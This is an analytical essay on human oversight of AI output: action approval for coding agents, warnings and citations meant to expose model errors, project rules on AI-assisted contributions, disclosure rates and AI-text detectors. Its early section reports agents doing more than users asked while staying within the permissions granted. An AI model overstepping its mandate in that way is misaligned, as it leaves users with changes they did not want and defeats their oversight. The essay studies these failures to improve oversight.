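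Developers who review code carefully can still be careless about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

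Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps they use agents more, and so hear of more incidents and see more approval requests. The survey cannot show whether this is the reason, and Wu and colleagues did not set out to recruit a representative sample. Still, the result does not support the idea that people who know the risks will approve actions more carefully.

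Asking users for approval less often does not necessarily mean less oversight. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped checking routine commands and started watching the direction of the work. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of requests for individual permissions. Some users who reject a plan have probably just changed their minds about what to build. Still, a plan describes the task in terms the user understands and cares about, which a single shell command often does not.

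Individual permissions also don't stop an agent from doing more than the user asked. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did this while staying within the permissions the participants had granted. A user could check every command, find each one safe, and still end up with changes she didn't want.

### Cues that point to the error

The more promising measures help users find the mistake. Linked sources did this in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and Blanchard and colleagues report that participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a visible inconsistency.

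An inconsistency in a model's answer works as a warning because readers can notice it without knowing the subject. If a model generates a claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy and, two sentences later, advice that pregnant women should avoid it, anyone who reads both sentences knows that something is wrong. But designers cannot count on this cue, since the most dangerous errors are often consistent with the rest of the answer.

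Sources help by making answers easier to check, and research on explanations supports this. In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. But people still have to use the sources. Participants in an experiment have little to do besides answer the question, whereas the people in Pew's browsing study hardly ever opened a cited source. A link can also reassure readers who never open it, even when the page does not support the claim.

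Users know better which answers to suspect when they are told where a system tends to fail. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on three kinds of task, descriptions of such failures helped people find more of the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately. A useful notice might therefore read "this assistant often gives outdated registration deadlines" instead of "this assistant can make mistakes". Somebody has to discover these patterns first and update the descriptions when the model changes. Users are unlikely to discover the patterns alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even experts may struggle to recognise where AI performs poorly.

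Other cues depend on information that the model or its developer would have to supply. In one set of experiments, researchers adjusted the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, and users' confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy. In another, users responded to a statement that no data existed to answer their question. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's chatbot would display such a statement unprompted, since a model that invents an answer usually gives no sign that the data are missing.

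Few of these studies measure checking itself, so they rarely show whether a cue led anyone to check. In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, 60 per cent of the students who saw the warning and kept their diagnosis explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of those who kept theirs without seeing the warning. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but it may mean that the warning prompted some extra thought that the trial's main result did not show.

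Blanchard and colleagues suggest that linked sources may lead more people to attempt a check, while descriptions of a system's failures may help more of those checks succeed. To test this, researchers would have to count attempted and successful checks separately and compare types of content. None of the studies in the review varied the type of content within a single experiment, so it remains unknown whether people who have learned that citations are risky check a citation more carefully than the sentence beside it.

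## Writing a rule that binds contributors

A chatbot's developer can simply tell users to check the output. Software projects, encyclopedias and research archives need firmer rules, because their gatekeepers have to reject specific contributions from people who may object. Gatekeepers want to know whether a contributor understood and checked the work, but they can judge only from the work itself, whatever the contributor wrote about it, and occasionally a trace such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

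These signs are only loosely related to how carefully a contributor worked. Some people write much like a language model. A label shows that the contributor used a tool and was honest about it, but not how much they checked. An invented reference is good evidence that an error got past the author, but plenty of careless work has no invented references. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether anyone can identify AI-generated patches if their submitters don't want to say, and whether it matters if a project really cares about quality.

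Suppose a programmer asks a model to write a patch, which is a set of proposed changes to a shared program. The patch is 300 lines long and passes the project's automatic tests. He reads it once and follows most of it, but he couldn't explain one of its functions, a self-contained piece of the code. He submits the patch anyway. Even if the function is sound, he may have broken a rule, depending on which project he sent it to.

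### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle in advance what is allowed, and standards, which leave somebody to judge each case afterwards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely for the conditions is a standard. The speed limit is easy to obey and enforce, but it penalises a safe driver on an empty road and allows a dangerous one in fog. The duty to drive safely can deal correctly with both if whoever applies it has good judgement, but a driver can't be sure beforehand what it requires.

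For contributors, "do not submit model-written code" is close to a rule, while "submit only work you understand" is a standard. Policy drafters have tried four main approaches: banning model-written work, requiring a human to review it, requiring labels and signatures, and penalising contributors only when the work itself proves neglect. Policies often combine two or more of these.

It is still hard to tell how common each approach is. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers 70 open-source organisations. It lists whether each policy is permissive, a ban or undecided, whether it requires disclosure, when the organisation adopted it, and whether the main concern was quality, copyright or ethics. A permissive policy can still demand a lot of contributors. LLVM and the Linux kernel, for example, let contributors use any tool but require them to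 review what it produces. Counting permissive policies would therefore not show how many projects require human review.

The survey also includes only policies that somebody noticed. It began with 32 organisations and grew partly because readers sent in more, and it lists large foundations alongside single programs. Projects without a written policy had little chance of being included, so the survey can't show what share of open-source projects have any rule.

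### Bans

Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, has one of the simplest bans. In April 2024 its council forbade contributions created with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, ethics and quality. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, changed its guidelines to treat code from a language model as "tainted", or of doubtful origin. Developers need written approval from the project's core team to add such code.

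A ban makes most sense when the worry is copyright. If a project's leaders fear that a model has reproduced somebody else's code, reading the result carefully doesn't help much, because the contributor probably wouldn't recognise the original. A ban targets carelessness much less accurately. Gentoo's would exclude the programmer's patch even if he understood every line, but it would not apply if he had copied the puzzling function from an old internet forum without understanding it.

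The English Wikipedia prohibits editors from using a large language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. The ban is mainly about quality, since according to Wikipedia's guideline, generated text often violates the encyclopedia's core content policies, such as the requirement that sources support what an article says.

Editors adopted this text in March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Many had regarded the previous guideline as a placeholder. It said only that models should not be used to generate new articles "from scratch", and it was summarised as "Don't do it". An editor could write two sentences and generate the next ten paragraphs, or add generated text to an existing article, without breaking the rule.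 The summary was blunter than the rule, and neither specified which uses were acceptable.

The first exception in the new guideline concerns an editor's own writing. An editor may ask a model to suggest improvements and adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The wording has varied. Adair quotes a version that allows "refinements", while Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia bans use of AI generated content* quotes a narrower one that allows "basic copyedits". Correcting a verb fits both versions. Reorganising a clumsy paragraph might be a refinement, but it is hard to call a basic copyedit, and it comes close to the rewriting that the guideline prohibits. Wikipedia's project page on large language models describes basic copyediting as inherently different from rewriting, and the guideline as a "near-blanket ban".

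Even a small edit can fall outside the exception. If an editor writes that "some historians" doubt a date and the model shortens this to "historians", the sentence reads better but makes a claim that the source may not support. The guideline warns about this kind of change. An editor who wants to stay within the exception therefore has to compare each suggestion with the source, much as he would check generated text.

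The second exception allows editors to use LLMs to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages. Wikipedia's guideline on these translations lets editors keep the raw output in a personal or draft area while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. The tag adds the page to a public list of translations awaiting review. This exception is precise and fairly easy to apply, because anyone can see whether the tag is there and compare the translation with the original.

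Deciding whether somebody has broken the main ban is harder. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that English Wikipedia acknowledges that some people write like language models and tells editors not to reject text for its style alone. They should consider how well the text complies with the core content policies and look at its author's other recent edits. But those policies applied before the ban, so editors could already remove a sentence that cited a book for something the book did not contain, whether a person or a model wrote it.

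The ban mainly helps when an editor admits to using a model or has left clear evidence of it. Other volunteers can then remove the text without first finding every error or debating each sentence with the editor, which could take hours. They will also remove some accurate text. Voters on the German-language Wikipedia accepted a similar trade-off in February 2026, when almost two-thirds of them backed a broad ban that still allowed AI-assisted translation, error detection and research.

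### A human in the loop

LLVM's developers tried to keep the useful contributions that a ban would exclude. Poor contributions had always been a nuisance, but LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project managed without a formal policy until language models increased their number in 2025. Under the new policy, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model produced before asking another member to review it. They remain the author and are fully accountable. They should also be able to answer questions about the work and be confident that it is worth maintainers' time to review.

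The programmer has read all 300 lines, so he has met part of the first requirement. LLVM's policy does not define a review, so it is debatable whether he has also reviewed them. Reading a function without understanding it probably shouldn't count as a review, but a maintainer cannot tell from the patch how closely the programmer read the code.

The requirement to answer questions is more useful because a maintainer can check it by asking one. But she has to ask about the right part of the patch. If the contributor can't explain one of its 12 functions and she asks about three at random, she has a one-in-four chance of picking that one. She will do better if she picks the function that looks strangest to her, but to find it she has to read the patch closely, which is work the policy was supposed to save her.

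He could also give her question to the model and paste back its reply. LLVM's developers object to this because "passing maintainer feedback to an LLM doesn't help anyone grow". Pasted replies are also worthless as evidence that he understands the code. It is more innocent to ask the model to explain the function, test the explanation against the code, and then reply in his own words, because by then he understands the function, as her question was meant to ensure. A maintainer may be unable to tell from the reply which he did.

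LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write patch descriptions themselves, using tools only for translation or copy-editing. The description should cover the reason for the change, how it works, its expected effect, and any open questions or uncertainties. An honest programmer would list the function among the uncertainties, and the maintainer could then look at it first or ask him to remove it. This depends on his honesty, but saying what he is unsure of is much more specific than promising that he was careful.

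Some parts of the policy are precise. Contributors must label work that contains substantial amounts of generated content, to help reviewers rather than to track which parts of LLVM a model wrote. Software agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. Nobody may use AI to fix a problem that maintainers have marked as a "good first issue", which is a small, usually non-urgent task set aside to help newcomers learn the code. A model's fix would waste that opportunity even if it was correct and well checked.

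The most important test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it, which LLVM calls its "golden rule." LLVM's developers call contributions that fail this test "extractive," a term they take from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* and apply particularly to unreviewed model output.

Whether a patch is worth the time it takes to review is a separate question from whether the programmer understood it. The golden rule can therefore admit careless work. If his 300 lines take three hours to review and fix a crash that affects thousands of people, they may be worth the time even with one obscure function. The rule can also exclude careful work, since a patch that tidies up an option hardly anyone uses may be extractive even if he can explain every line. Its practical advantage over a ban is that a maintainer does not have to prove that anyone used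 a model.

A maintainer who thinks a patch breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. LLVM's developers advise contributors to make such a patch smaller, simpler or more useful, but admit that these factors are "impossible to weigh objectively" and leave the decision to maintainers. If the contributor doesn't improve the patch enough, maintainers ask moderators to lock the conversation. The programmer could split his patch, leave the function for later, and submit 100 lines that he does understand.

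LLVM's examples of good practice include a more objective check, a proof from Alive2, which is a tool that checks mathematically whether a change to a program preserves its meaning. LLVM says a patch with such a proof carries "a strong signal of value and correctness". The contributor's understanding of the code then matters much less, because a maintainer can rely on the proof. Most contributions have no equivalent. The programmer's tests had passed, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

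### Labels and signatures

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have used a signature and, for several months, a label. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person submitting the patch must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the code.

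A signature gives maintainers someone to question if the code fails, and the thought of being questioned may make a contributor more careful. But it does not show that he understood the code. The document never mentions understanding, although Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, told developers in October 2026 that he expects them to understand their code whatever tools they use. The programmer with the 300-line patch could sign the document in good conscience because he has the right to submit the code, has read it, and is willing to take the blame.

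Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool they used and its model version. In July 2026 Corbet, who maintains the documentation, circulated a change by his colleague Christian Brauner that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". In October about 30 developers at the annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the requirement, largely because few contributors were complying. By early November it was gone from the documentation.

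The developers had trouble settling the wording because they wanted the label for different purposes. Corbet (2026) recalled on the project's mailing list that naming the model would help them find affected code if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if the model turned out to produce a particular kind of security flaw. He did not know whether either use would prove worthwhile. Both require the label to name the model and stay in the permanent record. A reviewer deciding how to read a patch mainly needs to know what the model did, and only until the review is over.

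Brauner's version stopped the free advertising he disliked, but it also made it impossible to look up the patches that a particular model had helped to write. It did give reviewers the only thing that Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, said he needed, which was the "signal" that someone had used a language model (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Konstantin Ryabitsev proposed adding a few words on how the contributor had used the model, such as for design, code or tests. That would have helped reviewers more, because they could have seen whether a model had written only the tests or also the code, in which case the tests may share the code's mistakes.

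The summit's solution was to move the information to the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leave it out of the permanent record. Ryabitsev had suggested this in 2025, and Jakub Kicinski had argued that such details mattered only during the review, as LWN, a Linux news site, reported at the time. But the consensus that year favored a permanent label, partly because it might help developers trace a specific tool's patches later.

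LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) criticises the change for giving up on tracing generated code. It argues that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will readily be able to tell whether generated code is responsible. That complaint is fair, though a label that most people left off would have been a poor way to tell. It also says that claiming American copyright in the kernel, and so enforcing its licence, will become impossible because nobody will know which parts a human wrote. This goes too far, since the American guidance it cites asks people who register a work to identify its human-written parts, and much of the kernel dates from long before language models could write code.

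Although the label was removed, a separate document still asks contributors to disclose their use of such tools, as Pinchart (2026) pointed out in July. That document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, suggests that contributors state which tools they used, which parts of the work the tools affected, what prompts they gave and how they tested the result. It leaves each maintainer free to treat the work like any other, reject it outright, ask for extra tests, examine it more closely or give it lower priority than human-written patches.

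Suppose the programmer follows this advice and says that a model wrote all 300 lines. One maintainer might review the patch normally and another might refuse to read it, and the guidelines would allow both. If he also admits that he can't explain one function, the patch is presumably less likely to be accepted. He may therefore have good reason to withhold information that the guidelines call for.

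The most detailed instructions in *AI Coding Assistants* are for the agents. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it and stop if it isn't real. Otherwise, it must write and test a fix, and state anything it could not build or test. It must never send the report itself. These steps are better evidence of the quality of the work than a signature is, because maintainers can see a reproduced bug or a test result, and running a test takes more work than promising to be careful. The document could easily add a similar request for human contributors to list any part they can't explain.

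Torvalds dislikes rules that single out AI. When Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed clear expectations about its use, Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers should also be forbidden to use compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes him as refusing to make "stupid rules" about tools. He has a point, since programmers rely every day on machine code they never read. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, and its developers can test whether it does. A one-line request to a model leaves much of the program's behavior unspecified, so somebody still has to judge whether the generated code fills those gaps well.

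### Proof of neglect

In May 2026 the research repository arXiv, where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication, took a much narrower approach. Its moderators act only on what Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, calls "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors failed to check a model's output (statement reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). They do not have to decide whether an author used a model or how well the author understood the paper. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's work before arXiv will.

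According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, the examples given of such evidence are invented references, chatbot comments left in the text, and placeholder data that the authors never replaced with real results. Dietterich announced the clarification on X rather than on a formal page of arXiv's website, so an author who read only the site could have missed it. Researchers may still use models to draft, edit and analyse, as The Next Web explains, so 404 Media's description of the rule as a ban for submitting "obviously AI-generated work" is too broad.

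The advantage of such a strict test is that it should rarely catch a careful author. Nobody who has read the final version would leave in a chatbot's offer to write a longer summary. An invented reference is slightly weaker evidence, because an author might have looked up 79 of 80 references and missed the last, or mistaken a similar title for the right one. Dietterich argues that, given such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That inference is sensible when a chatbot's comment has been left in the middle of the results, but harsh when the only evidence is a single bad reference.

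The test also misses a lot. An author can use software to confirm that each reference exists, delete any remarks by the chatbot, and submit a paper he has never read. His references may be real but not support his claims, which was the usual fault in the law students' assignments that Armin Alimardani examined. An altered number or a mistaken step in a proof would not normally be incontrovertible evidence either, because people also make those mistakes without a chatbot. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that research-integrity campaigners welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it properly.

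If the programmer wrote a paper about his patch and included the code, he would probably risk a ban for leaving in a comment where the model offered to add error handling, even if he had checked everything else. He would not risk one for including the function he couldn't explain, though it could do more damage than a comment he would have caught in a two-minute read.

Co-authors have a particular reason to object, because Dietterich's statement relies on arXiv's code of conduct, which makes each author fully responsible for the whole paper. If 12 people write a paper and one of them adds a section with invented references the night before the deadline, the statement makes no exception for the other 11, even if they checked their own sections thoroughly. A doctoral student among them could be unable to post papers for a year just as she is looking for a job.

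Holding every author responsible gives each one a reason to ask who checked the references. But if 12 authors each checked the same 80 references, they would make 960 checks between them. If each assumes that somebody else is doing it, nobody may check at all. The kernel's sign-off avoids part of this problem by naming the individual who answers for each patch. A research team could similarly record who verified the bibliography and who reran the analysis. An archive could then penalise the person who accepted the task, although teams might be tempted to give it to their most junior member.

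### Judgement and arbitrariness

The choice between these approaches depends partly on which mistakes a project can tolerate. Suppose a project receives 1,000 contributions, 600 of them written with a model. Of the model-written contributions, 120 are careless, and of the other 400, 20 are careless. A maintainer who judges each contribution recognises 70 per cent of the careless ones but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the careful ones. One in ten of the careless model-written contributions contains undeniable proof of carelessness.

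| Approach | Careless work stopped | Careful work stopped | Careless work let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that everyone obeys | 120 | 480 | 20 |
| Maintainer's judgement | 98 | 86 | 42 |
| Action only on undeniable proof | 12 | 0 | 128 |

A label alone would stop none of these contributions, although it might help the maintainer judge them. The ban keeps out more careless work than the other rules do, but also more careful work. It saves the maintainer time as well, because at half an hour each, judging all 1,000 contributions takes 500 hours, while reviewing the 400 that remain under the ban takes 200.

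The result for the ban assumes that everyone obeys it, which is unrealistic. If careful contributors obeyed and careless ones did not, the ban would keep out 480 good contributions and none of the bad ones. Torvalds made a similar objection in January 2026 to adding language about AI "slop" to the kernel's documentation, arguing that documentation would never solve the problem because the people who send slop don't label it.

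Judgement does fairly well in this example only because the maintainer is right most of the time, and people running real projects rarely know how often their maintainers are right. An open standard can be defended because it leaves the decision to somebody who knows the code, the project's needs and how much time she has. A fixed limit would be easier to apply but also easier to evade. If LLVM's developers refused any generated patch of more than 200 lines, the programmer could divide his into two patches of 150 and still not understand the function. Maintainers are also the ones who lose their evenings to bad patches, and in volunteer projects nobody can make them review anything.

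Critics of open standards object that people can't tell in advance what the standards require. Two maintainers can disagree about whether the same patch is worth reviewing, and LLVM's policy gives them no common measure. The policy allows a maintainer who is tired or dislikes AI to send the standard reply. The contributor may respond by improving the patch, but the policy describes no appeal to a second maintainer if he thinks the first was wrong.

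Newcomers are likely to suffer most from this. When a maintainer can't tell whether someone understood a patch, she will reasonably consider what she knows about the person. She may trust a colleague of ten years to deal with any problem in the odd function of the 300-line patch, but suspect that a stranger who sent the same patch understood none of it. Her guess may be right on average, but it makes trust hard for the stranger to earn, because he needs accepted patches to earn it.

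LLVM's developers note that maintainers used to review almost any change from a stranger, because posting one was a sign that the stranger might become a long-term contributor. Models have made that sign much easier to produce. The policy therefore advises newcomers to begin with small contributions that they fully understand, and it reserves the easiest tasks for people who do them without AI. At the kernel summit, Thomas Gleixner half-joked about introducing a "Not-assisted-by" label, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. A newcomer could add such a label falsely.

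A developer who writes English as a second language may use a model to turn his notes into a clear description of a patch, and the result may read as if he had generated the whole thing. LLVM expressly allows tools for translation and copy-editing, as Wikipedia does within limits, and Wikipedia's warning about style also helps protect such writers. But both projects expect people to review what the model wrote, and a person who needs help to write English may not notice that a translation has changed his meaning. He can at least keep his original notes and offer them if a maintainer asks.

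Projects can make decisions less arbitrary without replacing judgement with a fixed rule. A maintainer could name the function that worries her instead of calling the whole patch extractive, so the contributor knows what to explain or remove. A second maintainer could review disputed rejections, though this would take time from the maintainers the policy is meant to protect. LLVM's precise prohibitions also help, because a newcomer can read before he starts that he must not use AI on a "good first issue", while he can't learn from the policy whether his patch will be worth three hours of somebody's time.

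## Disclosure rules and the detection of undeclared use

Disclosure rules depend on people declaring their use of a model, and few contributors to the Linux kernel did. Academic journals have imposed the same duty on a much larger scale. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025 about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these (3,556) allowed it but required authors to disclose it, and only 27 banned it.

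He and Bu found that AI-assisted writing grew quickly from 2023, and that the rate of growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without an AI policy. This is less of a failure than their paper's title suggests, because a rule that allows authors to use AI if they disclose it gives them little reason to use it less. A better test is whether authors disclose their use, and hardly any did. In the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, or about one in a thousand.

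### What the estimate can miss

He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in abstracts, because language models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 per cent of human-written abstracts and 9 per cent of model-written ones. If it appears in 3 per cent of this month's abstracts, the model wrote about a quarter of them, since 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. He and Bu combined many adjectives and chose the share that best fitted all the counts.

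The result is an estimate for a group of papers. It cannot show which papers used AI, or whether a model wrote the text or only polished it. The method misses AI use that doesn't affect the wording, such as help with data analysis, and it can count formulaic technical prose or the writing habits of non-native English speakers as signs of AI use. Three other ways of estimating AI use showed similar growth, but they also relied on the text alone.

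The count of disclosures also has limits. He and Bu looked in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. They also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted before the rule existed. Disclosure was rising, from 0.01 per cent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

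He and Bu estimated that, in that last quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Even if their search had missed nine out of ten disclosures, the ratio would still be about four to one.

### When authors have a section to fill in

Authors disclose much more often when a venue gives them a place to do it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model for its 2026 meeting, and warned that it could reject the submissions of those who didn't. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found a disclosure in 64 per cent of the 19,525 papers submitted. Computer scientists may be more willing than other researchers to admit using AI, so having a place to disclose probably doesn't explain the whole difference from journals.

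For 2027, ICLR made the section mandatory and supplied a sample statement. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 randomly drawn submissions that had one. None of the submitting authors said they had not used AI. In 61 papers they reported help with the text or similar tasks, and in 24 they described AI doing research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own.

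A required statement can also become a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one disclosure repeated word for word in 95 of the 2026 submissions, a repetition that shared authors did not explain. According to the disclosure, a model had only polished the language and the authors took full responsibility for the content. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI-generated text, classified the disclosure as AI-generated.

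Even a sincere disclosure gives readers little evidence that authors checked the AI's output. Most of the 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors accepted it in only 23 per cent of the ICLR disclosures. When authors say they reviewed everything, readers have to take their word for it, as they do with LLVM's labels.

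### Unclear thresholds

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a survey by the publisher Springer Nature in which researchers said they had not disclosed about half of their use of language models. Among doctoral students and other early-career researchers, the share was more than three quarters. Concealment also occurs outside science. In the Melbourne workplace survey, 57 per cent of respondents admitted to hiding their use of AI or presenting its output as their own.

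Some authors may not think they have anything to declare. Chemaya and Martin (2023) surveyed 271 academics for *Perceptions and Detection of AI Use in Manuscript Preparation for Academic Journals*. Of these, 22 per cent thought authors should acknowledge using ChatGPT to correct grammar, and 52 per cent thought they should acknowledge using it to rewrite text. Only 5 per cent would have required an acknowledgment for grammar corrections made in Microsoft Word, so a tool's reputation seems to matter as well as what it does.

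Three years later, researchers still disagreed about when disclosure was necessary. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked respondents to rate how necessary it was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating was 4.02 for generating synthetic data, 2.96 for writing or editing code and 2.46 for finding relevant literature. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when the author supervised it closely.

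On this view, an author who has checked everything has less to disclose. That is reasonable, but it makes a missing disclosure hard to interpret, because the author may have checked the work and found nothing worth mentioning, or may be hiding careless use. Policies give authors little guidance. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences and at all four of the field's main societies, but none of the societies specified what details a disclosure should contain.

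### The cost of admitting it

Authors may also expect to lose trust by disclosing AI use, and there is good evidence that many people do. In the 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people and organisations that disclosed using AI were trusted less than those that did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16 per cent, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

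Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. This gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose an author loses 10 units of reputation by admitting AI use and 25 by being exposed. An author who stays silent then loses less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent (10 ÷ 25).

The penalty for disclosing AI use depends on the reader and the kind of writing. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people judge six kinds of communication. Disclosure generally made authors seem less trustworthy and competent, most of all in social and personal writing, but readers who knew more about AI minded less. Leysen and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, written by a model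 or edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than those who had to guess did.

Scientists will mainly want to know whether disclosing AI use makes a paper less likely to be accepted. Leysen and colleagues tested this with six AI reviewers, because conferences increasingly use AI in reviewing. They changed only the disclosure statement in 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

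If human reviewers react in the same way, authors have little to fear from disclosing that a model edited their prose, but those who relied on it heavily have a reason to describe its contribution as editing. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a disclosure alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

### What text detectors detect

If authors won't declare their use of AI, a gatekeeper can try to detect it. The detector Pangram, for example, splits a document into passages, by default about 250 to 350 words long, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The document's score is the share of passages with a probability above 75 per cent.

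Such a score depends only on the wording, so it can't show whether anyone checked the text. A detector may flag a researcher who writes a paper in hesitant English, asks a model to rephrase it, and compares every sentence with her original. It will probably pass a less careful colleague who writes his paper without a model but cites several studies he has never opened.

Detectors can also fail to distinguish permitted help from forbidden help. Chemaya and Martin had GPT-3.5 edit 2,716 abstracts, nearly all published before ChatGPT existed or soon after. A leading detector often gave high AI scores to abstracts in which the model had only corrected the grammar. For 24 per cent of the abstracts, it scored the grammar-corrected version higher than the full rewrite. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent test of five detectors on 50,156 peer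 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classified human reviews polished by a model as AI-written.

### Why a flag may point to an innocent author

Even a detector that makes few mistakes can accuse many innocent people when few authors have used AI. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of authors who used AI (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of those who did not (its false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 authors, the results depend heavily on how many used AI:

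| | 20% used AI | 2% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Other authors flagged | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| All authors flagged | 220 | 67 |
| Share of flagged authors who are innocent | 18% | 73% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so many more innocent authors that the 5 per cent wrongly flagged outnumber the guilty authors correctly flagged. A flagged author in that column is only 27 per cent likely to have used AI, but an editor who knows only that the detector is "90 per cent accurate" could easily assume the likelihood is 90 per cent.

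Newer detectors may do much better. The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, reported that audits of one, Pangram, had found a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, only about 5 per cent of flagged authors would be innocent, even if just 2 per cent of all authors had used AI.

But this assumes that any use of AI breaks the rules. Suppose instead that a journal allows authors to polish their text with AI, and that of its 1,000 authors, 20 break the rules, 300 only polish and 680 use no AI. If the detector flags 18 of the rule-breakers, a fifth of those who polished and almost nobody else, it flags about 79 people. Of these, 61 (77 per cent) have done nothing wrong, even though the detector almost never flags purely human text.

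### Two ways to use a detector

The organisers of ICLR 2026 used detectors only to decide what people should check. They had reason to check, because Pangram classified 21 per cent of the conference's peer reviews as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR (2026) explains in its retrospective that it ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of particular papers, which reviews both had classified as entirely generated. Area chairs could consider this when judging whether a review was poor. ICLR promised to act on a paper only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or reference.

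The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, relied much more directly on a detector. They required authors to write the final text substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. A detector suits this rule better than it suits a duty to check, because the rule concerns who wrote the words. The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of submissions, without review.

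The chairs measured shorter passages than Pangram's default, so that a few generated sentences would be less likely to get a whole page flagged. They also tested the detector on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50 per cent or more. The detector flagged none of their samples of permitted editing either, but there were only ten. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of the ten (0.75¹⁰).

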